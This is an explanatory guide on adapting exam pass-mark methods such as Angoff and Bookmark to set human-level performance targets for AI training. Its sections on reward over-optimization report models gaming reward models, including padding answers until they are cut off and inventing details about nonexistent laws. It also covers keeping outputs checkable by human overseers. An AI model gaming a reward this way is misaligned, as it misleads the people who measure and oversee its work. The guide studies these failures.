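# How to Set Human-Level Performance Targets for AI Training Using the Methods of Exam Pass Marks

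## What a pass mark is and why a trained system might need one

A pass mark is the lowest passing score on a test. Testing specialists call it a cut score, a point on a score scale that separates two categories. The procedure for choosing it is called standard setting. People judge the test, or the results of those who took it, and a rule turns their judgements into a number. Licensing boards and school systems use standard setting, and the methods go back at least to 1954, when Leo Nedelsky published one for multiple-choice exams.

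Developers of AI systems usually pick a measure of performance and train the system to score as high on it as possible. But sometimes there are reasons to prefer a system that performs at a chosen level, usually that of some group of people, and no better. This level is called a performance target. Setting one requires finding the right number, and examiners have worked on finding numbers of this kind for seventy years.

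### From a description to a number

Michael Kane, writing in The Bar Examiner (2002), distinguishes two senses of "standard": the performance standard, which is a description in words of how good is good enough, and the cut score, which is the point on the scale that represents that description. Kane gives the example of a lifeguard, who nearly everyone agrees must be able to swim out to someone in trouble and bring them back. A test also needs a distance, a time and a weight for the person in the water, and people who agree on the description can still disagree on these.

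To set a pass mark, examiners usually ask judges to picture a borderline candidate, someone who only just meets the standard. For a pool lifeguard test, this is the weakest swimmer the judges would still trust on duty. The judges then estimate how this person would do on each part of the test. The Angoff method, the best known, adds up their estimates for each question.

The pool's manager could also time a hundred applicants instead of relying on imagination. In *Setting Passing Scores*, Cizek (1996) gives the typical rule, which is to put the cut one standard deviation below the group's average. That standard is norm-referenced because it defines "adequate" by the scores of other people, called the reference group. Its weakness is that the cut falls in a year of poor applicants. A criterion-referenced standard instead specifies what a person must be able to do, such as tow an adult fifty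 metres, regardless of who else applies.

In practice the two kinds depend on each other. Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, argue that every cut score ultimately rests on norms. Their example is that nobody would require schoolchildren to run a mile in three minutes, because everybody knows roughly how fast people can run. They also deny that there is a "true" cut score that perfect judges would find. The education researcher Gene Glass went further in 1978 and called all such standards arbitrary. Kane concedes the point for some tests. A school leaver who knows slightly less algebra faces no particular consequence, so nothing determines how much algebra to require. Where falling short carries a specific risk, as with the lifeguard, the range of reasonable choices is much narrower. A developer who wants "human-level" performance in general,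 without naming a purpose, has the same problem as the algebra examiner, because nothing determines how high to set the target.

### How a measure and real quality come apart

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this works for language models. The model writes answers, each answer receives a number called the reward, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The updated model then repeats the process. People cannot score that many answers by hand, so developers collect comparisons, in which people pick the better of two answers, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices.

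Training raises the average score from the reward model, but people want higher average quality. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) links the two with the premise that raising the reward should also raise quality if the reward is a good proxy. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the reward model's score stands in for the choices of hired labellers in a controlled setting, and those choices stand in for the wishes of users. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts typical agreement between labellers at 60 to 75%.

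In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how real quality changes as a system is optimized against a reward model. Having people check quality at every step would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its judgments. As they optimized against the small models, the small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and then fell. The stretch past the peak, where the measured reward still rises while real quality drops, is called reward over-optimization.

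For the simplest kind of optimization, which samples many answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, Gao and colleagues fitted the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where R is the gain in real quality and d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the original model would write (it is the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence). The α term is the early gain and β the rate at which exploitation of the measure eats into it. A little calculus puts the peak at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. So in this setting "how good should the system try to be?" has an exact answer, and the answer is not "as good as possible".

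In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a model on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward that counted citations, jargon and words, and ignored whether the answer was right. The reward climbed steadily, but accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 0.500, which is chance, to 0.072. The model had mostly stopped giving answers, because its texts grew until they filled the length limit and the answer line, which came last, was cut off. It was right on about 66% of the 35 or so questions it still answered, though that is too few to show much.

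A collapse like that happens only when the measure is very bad. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found a milder problem using an ordinary reward model and the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Real quality levelled off and stayed there, while 41 to 66% of the total gain in reward came without any improvement in quality. The averages also hid specific failures. Models trained against one of the reward models invented details about nonexistent laws, towns and novels in 97 to 100% of probes, up from 83 and 95% before training, so training worsened an existing problem. Models trained against another reward model instead left 67 to 98% of plain factual questions unanswered.

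Not every flaw in a measure does harm. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a reward which is too high by the same amount everywhere still ranks all answers correctly. Some remedies also don't involve a target. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models instead of one and used the lowest of the five scores. In their tests, this removed over-optimization with answer selection, and also with reinforcement learning when they added a small drift penalty. A performance target may therefore help with a real and common problem, but it is one of several possible tools.

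### Floor, cap and target

"Train it to 70" can mean that 70 is a floor, a cap or a target. A floor requires a score of at least 70. A cap gives no extra reward for scoring above 70. A target penalizes any score above or below 70. The table applies each rule to the same three scores, using the squared distance from 70 as the target's penalty.

| Rule | System scores 60 | System scores 70 | System scores 90 |
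|---|---|---|---|
| Floor: at least 70 | fails | passes | passes |
| Cap: reward stops growing at 70 | reward 60 | reward 70 | reward 70 |
| Target: 70 and no better | penalty 100 | no penalty | penalty 400 |

A floor does not restrain a system that maximizes its score, because the system satisfies any floor it can reach. A cap removes the incentive to climb past 70, but a system that reaches 90 by luck or habit loses nothing by staying there. Only the target gives it an incentive to return to 70. A cap also has no effect unless training can reach it. Sahoo and Shenk's reward stopped counting extra length at around 308 words, but the length limit cut every text off before that, so the cap had no effect.

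An exam pass mark is a minimum. In Kane's definition, a candidate passes with a score "at or above" it, and a higher score is not penalized. Some AI evaluations already use pass marks this way. *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?* (2025) compares models with the pass threshold of professional privacy exams, and *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of everyday digital work, counts a task as passed at an overall 85% with no component below 3 out of 5. The procedure for setting such thresholds can be weak. *AusClinBench* (2026), a clinical benchmark, raised its threshold from 90 to 95% after earlier results were known, and lists this among its limitations.

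The analogy with exams covers only how to find a number. Once the number becomes a training target, two differences matter. The first is the effect of setting it too low. Zieky and Perie explain that a high pass mark fails some people who deserve to pass, a low one passes some who deserve to fail, and the right balance depends on which error does more harm. But good candidates can still do their best when the pass mark is too low, whereas a developer who sets a training target too low gets a worse system.

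The other difference is that a cut score describes the borderline candidate, the worst performer whom the judges would still accept. A system trained to exactly meet a lawyers' pass mark would perform like someone who barely passed the bar exam. A developer may want that, but it is a strange definition of "human level".

### What the target is for

Developers might want a target for at least three reasons, and each needs its own number.

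If the aim is to limit exploitation of a faulty measure, the pass mark should sit at or below the score where quality peaks, and it depends more on the measure than on any group of people. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a way to find this score, which goes back to Moskovitz and colleagues (2023). Developers train a model to maximize the reward without constraints, plot the reward against a trusted measure of quality, and mark the "proxy point" where quality starts to fall. They repeat this several times, keep the most cautious result, and train the real system only up to that point.

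A better reward model moves that point. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that the distance a model can usefully travel from its starting point, measured as KL divergence, grows with the logarithm of the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model. Ignoring constants, going from 100,000 comparisons to a million extends that distance by about a fifth. Two teams with the same task and the same human experts could therefore need different targets because one team bought more data.

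*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) objects that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The proxy-point method is consistent with this objection, because it finds the breaking point by going past it and using a trusted measure to detect the decline. Where no such measure exists, human performance can serve as a rough guess, since work by competent people probably scores in a range where the reward model is still reliable. This heuristic can place the target too low or too high.

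A system meant to imitate people needs a different kind of target. A developer building simulated pupils, perhaps for training teachers, wants to match both the typical score of real pupils and the spread of their scores. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), real fifth-graders answered on average 68.7% of reading questions correctly, while models told to play a fifth-grader scored close to perfect, and more capable models imitated worse. *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* (2026) reports a similar problem in algebra, where prompted models scored within 14 percentage points of the maximum whatever level of pupil the prompt described. The study's own method determines each answer from a map of the simulated pupil's knowledge, and its accuracy did follow the described level. A rival method matched its error rate, and the two could be distinguished only by measuring where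 the errors fell. A target for imitation has to come from a reference group and include more than an average score.

The last purpose of a pass mark is to keep a system's work within what people can check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) found that a model trained only to get grade-school maths right wrote solutions that people short of time struggled to evaluate. Training for checkable solutions helped, but the answers were somewhat less accurate. The limit is what the checkers can verify, which can be well beyond what they could do themselves. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026) notes that a student can confirm a result they could not have produced if there is an easy way to check it, but that checking otherwise takes real competence. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) models the chance of successful oversight as depending on the abilities of both the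 overseer and the system, and finds that it falls as the system gets stronger.

This last purpose may not need a lower target at all. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) leaves the problem-solving model unchanged and trains a separate model to rewrite its solutions in checkable form, with no loss of accuracy. The method has not yet been tested with human readers. If it works for them, a developer could keep the stronger solver and focus on explaining its solutions.

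An ordinary cut score matches none of these numbers, but the procedure for setting one may be more useful than the score. Judges who can estimate how a borderline candidate would do can presumably also try to estimate how an average fifth-grader would do, or which errors a hurried checker would catch. They have no comparable way to see where a reward model fails, so that evidence has to come from the reward model itself.

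### What researchers have tried so far

Examiners have tested the first half of the procedure, turning judges' opinions into a number, over decades and on many kinds of exam. AI evaluators have used existing pass marks as minimum scores. For training, Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models to match the reward earned by human-written examples, called demonstrations, rather than earn the highest reward available. Other researchers have capped rewards, and theorists have designed agents that aim for a chosen value, called an aspiration, over many steps.

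No published study appears to use a cut score from a panel of judges as the level a system trains toward. Rita and colleagues come closest, but they take their level directly from the reward model's scores for the demonstrations, and no judge decided that those demonstrations were good enough. The claim that a panel's cut score would work as a training target is an inference from two literatures that have so far been largely separate.

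## Deciding whose performance sets the target

A developer who takes a performance target from human results has to choose which people to test, which statistic to take from their scores, and what conditions they work under, each of which affects the target. In the same way, a pool manager who times a hundred applicants will get one number from competitive swimmers and another from people who answered a newspaper advertisement. The number will change again if the manager takes the fastest time instead of the median, or lets everyone wear fins.

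### Which people

The widest group that could set the target is everyone alive. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) uses this group to build a scale of difficulty. The paper notes that the group includes babies and people with cognitive decline, so "human level" may be easier to reach than it would be with healthy, educated adults. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes using adults who have finished upper secondary school. *GAIN* (2026), a test of when to follow a rule and when to deviate from it, used crowdworkers aged 23 or older with work experience and excluded students and full-time homemakers. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) chose a much narrower group for *TasteVal*, hiring experienced researchers who had recently worked at places like OpenAI and the University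 of Oxford.

The choice of whose performance sets the target matters more for tasks that need more training. Suppose lawyers score 80% on a test of contract law, everyone else scores 30%, and one adult in 250 is a lawyer. The average adult score is then 30.2%, which is accurate for adults as a whole but useless as a target for an AI legal assistant. On a task that nearly every adult learns, such as reading a bus timetable, lawyers and non-lawyers would score about the same, so the choice would hardly matter.

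The word "expert" doesn't specify precisely who should be in the group either. *SciPredict* (2026), which asks people and models to predict the results of scientific experiments, has an expert group in which 74.4% hold doctorates, 17.9% master's degrees and 7.7% bachelor's degrees. The researchers matched each person's field to the questions, which probably matters more than the degree, since a chemist with a doctorate lacks expertise in most of biology.

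Large samples can be unrepresentative too. One data set that Romero and colleagues use comes from ICAR, a public collection of reasoning tests, and has results from nearly 97,000 people in 199 countries. But their average age was 26, most were students, and about three quarters were in the United States. Testing ten times as many people in the same way would only give a more precise estimate of how this unusual group performs.

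### Which statistic

Suppose ten people take a test and score 40, 45, 50, 55, 60, 60, 65, 70, 80 and 95. The table shows the target each common statistic would give, and how that target would change if the top scorer had a bad day and got 75 instead of 95.

| Statistic | Target from these scores | Target if the 95 becomes a 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 62 | 60 |
| Median | 60 | 60 |
| 80th percentile | 70 | 70 |
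| Best attempt | 95 | 80 |

The best human attempt is the highest target but also the least stable, because it depends on one person. For the same reason, the Cohen method, which derives an exam's pass mark from the strongest students, uses a high percentile of the scores instead of the top score.

A vote among several people can also set the target. In *SYNCR* (2026), a benchmark of questions that require comparing several videos, four graduate-student volunteers each answered 800 questions, and the human score is the accuracy of their most common answer, with two-way ties counted as wrong. This score measures the group, which can do better or worse than its members. If the questions had two options and the four people erred independently, members who were each right 90% of the time would together score 95%. Members who were each right 60% of the time would score only 48%, because they would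 often tie.

Some published figures are weaker evidence of typical human performance than they sound. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that humans can solve 100% of its environments, which are small puzzle games without instructions. This shows that the games are solvable, but not that a typical player would solve all of them, so a developer who wanted typical human performance could not use 100% as the target.

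### Under which conditions

In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much test conditions alone can change human scores. They asked people 960 two-choice questions about images. People saw each image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they wanted, and saw the question either before the image or only after it. Average accuracy ranged from 66.9% when people saw the image briefly and then the question, to 81.0% when they saw the question first and had unlimited viewing time. On one set of questions, the gap reached 24 points. Of the 20 models tested, 13 beat the people who saw the image for only 80 milliseconds, and 6 beat those who saw the question first and had unlimited viewing time.

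The format of the questions also affected human scores. When Kang and colleagues restored the original answer options on some of the items, up to five per question, human accuracy fell by a further 16 to 21 points, partly because guesses are less likely to be right when there are more options. On V*, a test of finding small details in large images, the published human score is 98.95%, but their participants averaged at most 60.6% on a sample of the items, likely because they saw the images at a fixed size and couldn't zoom in. A target of 60.6% would therefore probably reflect how the images were displayed more than how well people can find the details.

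Deciding which tools people may use is harder, since people increasingly work with AI. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), in which AI agents build other AI agents, gave its human participants a soft limit of four hours per task and let them use an AI coding assistant. Jaffe and Sherburn instead forbade AI help with designing experiments and interpreting results, although an AI agent wrote the code for both humans and models. Both rules are defensible, but the first sets the target at the level of a person with an assistant, which will rise whenever the assistant improves. Burnell and colleagues want people to have the same tools as the AI system, but they note that this can spoil a test. For example, a test of historical knowledge no longer measures memory if everyone can search the internet.

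The target also depends on how much effort the people in the sample made. The volunteers who answered 800 questions each for *SYNCR* may have tired. Crowdworkers may click through without reading, so *GAIN* included dummy scenarios that told workers which answer to choose. Jaffe and Sherburn did the most to encourage effort, paying their experts to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before they started. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, that a poorly motivated sample gives an artificially low baseline and makes a model look riskier than it is. A system trained toward that low baseline would work as carelessly as the sample did.

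The natural rule for a training target is to test people under the conditions of the job. If the system will do the work of radiologists who have ten minutes and access to earlier scans, the radiologists whose performance sets the target should have the same time and access.

### What published baselines leave out

Most published human scores on benchmarks come with too little information for a developer to reuse them, although doing so would save money. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, used the literature on measurement theory and AI evaluation to draw up recommendations for designing, carrying out and reporting a human baseline. They turned these into a checklist and used it to review 115 baselines from evaluations of foundation models, which are large general-purpose AI models. They concluded that existing baselines are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough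 to measure differences between human and AI performance reliably.

Romero and colleagues cite the review for three common faults: small or convenience samples, humans and models tested on different questions, and no measure of uncertainty. McCaslin and colleagues draw on it to recommend that researchers calculate in advance how many participants they need, plan recruitment to avoid favouring one kind of person, give participants enough time and a reason to try hard, and report human and model scores using comparable statistics.

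Small samples give imprecise averages. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average score of four people has a standard error of 15/√4, or 7.5 points, so another four people from the same population could easily average ten points higher or lower. With 400 people, the standard error is 0.75 points.

Kang and colleagues found similar gaps in documentation when they audited 101 reports that introduced tests of visual question answering. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 or so gave a human score without the number of participants. One report stated a time limit and one stated the screen resolution. They note that the original studies may have been careful. But nobody can now recover the test conditions from the reports, and Kang and colleagues found that conditions can change a score by 14 points.

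McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts and wrote a standard for what reports with a human baseline should contain. The standard has two grades, a minimum and full credit.

| What to report | Minimum | Full credit adds |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Number, qualifications, field of expertise | Method of recruitment and any likely bias |
| Scores | Suitable summary statistics | Uncertainty, reasons for choosing the statistic, differences between the human and AI tests |
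| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | Incentives, and time spent on a typical question |

These rules cover only reporting, so a bad baseline can satisfy all of them. They also come from risk assessment rather than training. Still, a developer who can't fill in the table for a borrowed score doesn't know whose performance the system is being trained to match.

### Rescaling a score to the whole world

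Most human data come from narrow groups. One possible remedy is to estimate what a broader group would have scored. Romero and colleagues try to do this for the world population using language models.

Romero and colleagues start with test questions for which the share of people who answered correctly is public. Besides ICAR, their sources include PISA, which tests 15-year-olds internationally, and TIMSS, which tests schoolchildren in mathematics and science. They also use a two-minute reasoning test that 168,415 British adults took for the UK Biobank health study, and a set of 401 questions that 189 residents of the United States and Britain answered. They keep only questions that don't need a picture.

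The researchers next give a language model a prompt containing the question, the correct answer, a description of the test-takers and their success rate. In one PISA question, for example, students had to work out a man's walking speed from the length of his pace, and 19% of them got it right. The model has to estimate what percentage of the world's population would succeed under similar conditions, allowing for factors such as age, schooling, forgetting and health. The researchers repeat this with five models and 27 rewordings of the prompt.

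They then convert the estimated share of successful people, p, into a level of difficulty:

L = −log_B(p)

B is the base of the scale, and it says how many times rarer success becomes with each level. With B = 10, a question that everyone can answer sits at level 0, one that 10% can answer at level 1, and one that 1% can answer at level 2, because 0.01 is 10 to the power of −2. The walking question would sit at 0.72 if the world did as well as the students, and at 1 if the model put the world's success rate at 10%. (For part of the analysis Romero and colleagues use a version that adds half a level, which puts the 1% question at 2.5, so anyone comparing levels has to check which version produced them.)

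The conversion is meant to make different tests comparable. A score of 70% on an easy test may reflect the same ability as 30% on a hard one, in which case both would convert to the same level. A developer could then set a target such as "solves problems up to level 1 and no harder", where level 1 problems are those that one person in ten can solve, and apply it to tests that no human has taken. Romero and colleagues do not propose such a target.

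The check on the language models' estimates used cases where the answer was known. A model received the success rate of a subgroup, such as younger participants or one country, and had to estimate the rate of the full sample. On ICAR, the models were wrong by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with 6.8 points for simply assuming that the full sample did as well as the subgroup. On TIMSS, the models' errors ranged from 12.1 to 16.4 points, against 12.9 for the same assumption, and three of the five models did worse than the assumption. The models' estimates also correlated less well with the true rates (0.53 to 0.71) than the subgroup's own rates did (0.83).

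Errors on TIMSS depended on the country. In a group of mostly Western and English-speaking countries, the correlation between the estimates and the real results was about 0.59. In a second group, which included Singapore, South Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, it was about 0.02, so the estimates gave almost no indication of which questions people there would find hard. Romero and colleagues read this as a sign that the method gets predictably worse with cultural distance. Even if they are right, a worldwide estimate most needs the method to work outside Western and English-speaking countries, where most people live.

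The check is also easier than the real task, because the subgroup is part of the full sample and so the two rates are bound to be related. Nobody has a true rate for the world population to compare estimates with. On the PISA questions, one model's estimates for the world differed from the students' results by 13 points on average and another's by 33, so the choice of language model can make a large difference.

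An average error in percentage points also hides how much more the same error changes the level on difficult questions. If the true rate is 50% and the estimate is 53%, the level falls only from 0.30 to 0.28. If the true rate is 1% and the estimate is 4%, it falls from 2 to 1.4. A method accurate to three points is therefore good enough for questions that many people can answer, but poor for the rare skills where a developer might most want a limit.

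The base is also a problem, because it varies widely between kinds of demand. A language model also rated each question from 0 to 5 on 18 kinds of demand, such as knowledge or attention, following written descriptions whose levels were meant to be a factor of ten apart. Romero and colleagues compared these ratings with the estimated success rates and fitted a separate base for each group of demands. The bases ranged from about 1.3 for spatial reasoning to 32 for the length of a task, with 5.1 for knowledge. With these bases, the formula places a question that 1% of people can answer at level 1.3 for length, 2.8 for knowledge and about 20 for spatial reasoning. A base close to 1 means that the written levels barely track how many people succeed, so a target set in those levels has little meaning.

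Romero and colleagues compare their use of the world population to the choice of the metre, where agreeing on one length matters more than which length it is. On this view, the world population supplies the unit of measurement, and a developer can still place nurses or fifth-graders on the scale and choose either as the reference group. That seems the best use of the method once its estimates improve. For now, a developer who needs a target for a particular group will learn more from testing fifty of its members than from the current estimates.

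### Educated adults or the best of a few experts

Two proposals from 2026 show how widely reasonable choices can differ. Burnell and colleagues want to know how close AI systems are to general human ability. They divide cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and would test a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least upper secondary education. They would sample widely to capture the range of human ability, and would require this level of education because real-world work draws on knowledge that people usually acquire at school and in adulthood. People and systems would get the same instructions, answer format and tools. A system's result would be its place in the human distribution on each faculty, such as above the median or at the 99th percentile.

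Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether AI systems can replace skilled AI researchers at designing experiments. They recruited 24 experts for eight tasks, with at least two on each. An expert proposed experiments, an AI agent ran them, and the expert read the results and proposed more, with up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip and 120 hours overall. The experts' results varied a great deal, and the best human attempt on each task became the baseline. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, was about 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as this baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so a developer who wanted that model to work at the experts' level would now have to limit its performance.

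Taking the best attempt raises the bar above what any one expert usually achieves. If each expert succeeds with probability p, and their successes are independent, the probability that at least one of n experts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.6, a single expert succeeds 60% of the time. Two experts both fail with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so at least one succeeds 84% of the time. With three experts, the average per task in *TasteVal*, the figure is about 94%. The increase comes from adding experts, not from any expert becoming more skilled. These calculations assume that experts fail independently, which tends to overstate the increase because experts often fail the same task for the same reason. If they always failed together, the figure would stay at 60%.

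The best attempt in a sample also doesn't correspond to a fixed percentile. If researchers draw n people at random from a group, the best of them stands on average n/(n + 1) of the way up the group's distribution. That is the 67th percentile for two people, the 75th for three and the 91st for ten. A "best of at least two" target can therefore average as low as the 67th percentile, well below the top of the profession, and its average percentile rises with each additional expert. With two or three people, the actual result can also fall far from this average. Burnell and colleagues avoid the sample maximum because its uncertainty is hard to quantify.

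Their own statistic also sets a higher target than an average person would meet, because few people are above the median on all ten faculties. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real share is larger, but it is still well below half. Few people would meet the *TasteVal* target on every task either, since a different expert can supply the best attempt on each one. A developer who sets a separate target for each skill and then trains one system to meet them all will get a combination of skills that is rare among the people whose performance set the targets.

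A high bar is the cautious choice for an evaluation, because if a model beats the best of several well-paid experts, nobody can easily object that the humans weren't trying. A training target limits how far the system can go, so a lower bar is more cautious there. Someone who copies a baseline from a benchmark into a training objective should therefore expect it to be too permissive.

### Matching the group to the purpose

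A narrow group makes sense when the system will do skilled work. Users of a medical system want it to perform like a doctor, and including people without medical training would lower the target without making it a more useful measure of human performance. A narrow group also lets developers copy real working conditions, because a profession has typical tools and deadlines. However, experts are few and expensive, so the target is often based on only two or three people, and people who are all called experts can differ greatly in skill.

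The argument for a broad group is strongest when the system has to represent people in general. For example, a system that simulates members of the public to test a tax form should misread the form about as often as the public does, and in the same places. Experts would misread it too seldom. A broad sample also provides the spread of scores that the system needs to imitate. It usually costs less per person, so the sample can be large enough to give a precise estimate. But someone still has to decide whom to include, and a worldwide sample would mostly reflect the largest countries, as Romero and colleagues acknowledge about their own.

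If the target is meant to stop a system from exploiting a faulty reward model, the best attempt by a few experts is the riskiest standard to use, because it is the most likely to lie past the point where real quality begins to fall as the reward score rises. The median performance of ordinary competent professionals is a safer starting point.

If the target is meant to keep an AI system's work within what people can check, it should be based on another group, the people who do the checking. A bank whose junior staff review an AI system's reports should test those staff, giving them the same time per report as they have on the job. It should measure which errors they catch rather than how well they write reports.

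In most of these cases, a stated percentile of a clearly described group is a better target than a best attempt. Unlike "expert level", a target such as "the median of fifty practising tax advisers with their usual software and one hour per case" is specific enough for another team to reproduce, and anyone who finds it too low can ask for the 75th percentile instead.

Cost is the obstacle to testing more experts. Jaffe and Sherburn put the average cost of a human run at $9,123, including computing, or about $219,000 for their 24 runs. Ten experts on each of the eight tasks would have cost about $730,000. Where testing people is too expensive or legally impossible, McCaslin and colleagues allow a report to use thresholds from a survey of experts, who judge what score would matter without taking the test themselves.

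## Turning expert judgement into a number

Examiners have several ways to collect experts' opinions, which differ mainly in what the experts look at. In the Angoff and Bookmark methods, judges read the tasks and estimate how a borderline candidate would do on them. In the borderline-group and contrasting-groups methods, judges assess real people or samples of their work, and the cut score comes from those people's test scores. The Hofstee method adds limits on how many candidates may fail, and the Cohen method uses the best candidates' scores instead of judges to set the cut score. Examiners designed all of these methods for people, so any claim about how well they suit AI tasks is inferred from how the methods work.

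### Estimating success on each task

William Angoff described his method in 1971 and credited the idea to Ledyard Tucker. In his main version, a judge decided whether the borderline candidate would get each question right, then counted the yeses. In a footnote, Angoff suggested estimating the probability of a right answer instead, and Cizek recounts that this second version became the widely used one.

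Suppose a developer wants an assistant that reviews tenancy agreements as well as a barely competent paralegal. Three experienced paralegals estimate the chance that such a person would succeed at each of five tasks.

| Task | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the notice period | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Check the deposit against the legal limit | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
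| Spot two clauses that conflict | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Identify an unenforceable clause | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Rewrite that clause so a court would uphold it | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| **Total** | **3.1** | **2.8** | **3.7** | **3.2** |

Someone with a 0.9 chance of success at a task earns an average of 0.9 points on it, so each column adds up to the score one judge expects from the borderline candidate. Averaging the three judges' totals gives a cut score of 3.2 out of 5, or 64%.

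Besides the average, Zieky and Perie allow the median, which is 3.1 here, or a trimmed mean, which leaves out the strictest and most lenient judges. They advise organisers who plan to trim to tell the judges beforehand, because those left out may otherwise suspect discrimination. They also suggest that judges who dislike probabilities imagine a hundred borderline candidates and say how many would succeed.

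An exam candidate can't score 3.2 on five questions, and Cizek advises rounding a fractional cut score up. On a test this short, that would raise the pass mark from 64% to 80%. A developer doesn't have to round, because a system can attempt each task many times and average 64%.

The last column matters more for training than for an exam. A system that always succeeded at the three hardest tasks, found the notice period one time in five and never checked the deposit correctly would also score 3.2, but it would not perform like a borderline paralegal. Kaftandjieva (2004), in *Standard Setting*, describes two rules that examiners can choose between. Under a compensatory rule, strength in one area makes up for weakness in another, while a conjunctive rule requires a minimum in each, as when a learner driver must pass both the theory and road tests. A developer who wants the system's errors to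 resemble a person's could train toward the five task averages instead of the total.

### Discussion and a reality check

Most panels now use a modified Angoff method, with two or more rounds of estimates. In the procedure that Zieky and Perie recommend, judges first write down their own estimates. If the estimates differ widely, a judge who gave one of the highest explains why, then a judge who gave one of the lowest does the same, and all the judges may revise their estimates. Organisers often show the judges how real candidates performed. If only 40% of practising paralegals can identify the unenforceable clause, Judge C has a good reason to reconsider the estimate of 0.65, since the borderline candidate is usually weaker than average. Some specialists object that using real results makes the standard less criterion-referenced.

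Discussion sometimes brings judges' cut scores closer together without changing the average much. In an example from Cizek, 13 judges rated ten questions. Their individual cut scores ranged from 57% to 82% in the first round and from 63% to 79% in the second, but the average rose only from 72.6% to 73.8%.

In *Possibility of independent use of the yes/no Angoff and Hofstee methods*, Kim, Kang and Park (2022) found a larger shift. Fourteen specialists judged all 320 questions of the Korean medical licensing exam in five rounds, using the original yes-or-no version of Angoff's method. Between rounds they saw each other's answers and the share of real candidates who would pass. The cut fell from 217 points to 198, which raised the pass rate from 88% to 95%, and nearly all of the change came in the first three rounds. The process took 800 minutes. The judges agreed more closely at the end, but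 this is weak evidence that they had found the right number, because they had seen each other's answers.

Yes-or-no judgements are quicker but can distort the cut. If the borderline candidate has a 60% chance on every question, a judge who answers "yes" to anything above even odds will set the cut at 100%. With the paralegals' estimates in the table, counting 0.5 and above as "yes" gives a cut of 80%, 0.6 and above gives 67%, and 0.7 and above gives 53%. Park (2022), in *Possibility of using the yes/no Angoff method as a substitute*, converted real estimates for the Korean exam the same way, and 60% was the threshold that gave a cut similar to the one from the original percentages. A developer who uses the quick version should therefore tell judges what chance of success counts as a "yes".

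### Can judges do what Angoff requires?

The method's critics doubt that judges can picture a borderline candidate. Cizek describes a 1993 report for the US National Academy of Education which suggested that judges may be unable to form such a picture or keep it in mind, and recommended that the national school assessment stop using the method. A study by Impara and Plake, cited by Cizek, Bunch and Koons (2004) in *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Performance Standards*, gives this doubt some support. Even teachers who knew both the test and the students were not very accurate at predicting how many borderline students would answer a question correctly. Inexperienced judges also tend to drift toward average ratings, according to *An inexpensive retrospective standard setting method based on item facilities*.

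This problem is probably worse for many AI tasks. A paralegal has watched colleagues search for notice periods, but few people have watched anyone solve an abstract puzzle from an AI benchmark, so judges' estimates for such puzzles would be little better than guesses. The Angoff method should work best on tasks from ordinary jobs, with judges who have supervised people doing them. Its great advantage is that nobody has to take the test first. Judges can also picture a typical paralegal instead of a borderline one, if the developer wants that level.

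The extended Angoff method covers tasks scored in points rather than marked right or wrong. Judges estimate how many points the borderline candidate would get, such as three out of six for an essay. But they need to understand the scale. If a reward model gave one contract summary 2.7 and another 3.4, no judge could say which score a borderline paralegal would earn. Angoff estimates can therefore set a target for tasks with a clear scoring rule, but not directly for a reward model's score.

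### Placing a marker among ordered tasks

In the Bookmark method, organisers use real candidates' results to arrange the tasks from easiest to hardest. Each judge reads through the tasks in order and, instead of estimating a probability for every one, marks the point where the borderline candidate's chance of success falls below a set value, usually 67%.

The marker's position has to be converted into a score. In an example from Cizek and colleagues, 12 judges placed their markers between the second and sixth pages of the ordered booklet for a 50-point British reading test for 11-year-olds. The cut score came out at 15 or 16 points, because a pupil with a two-in-three chance of answering one of those early questions correctly would also get some of the harder ones right.

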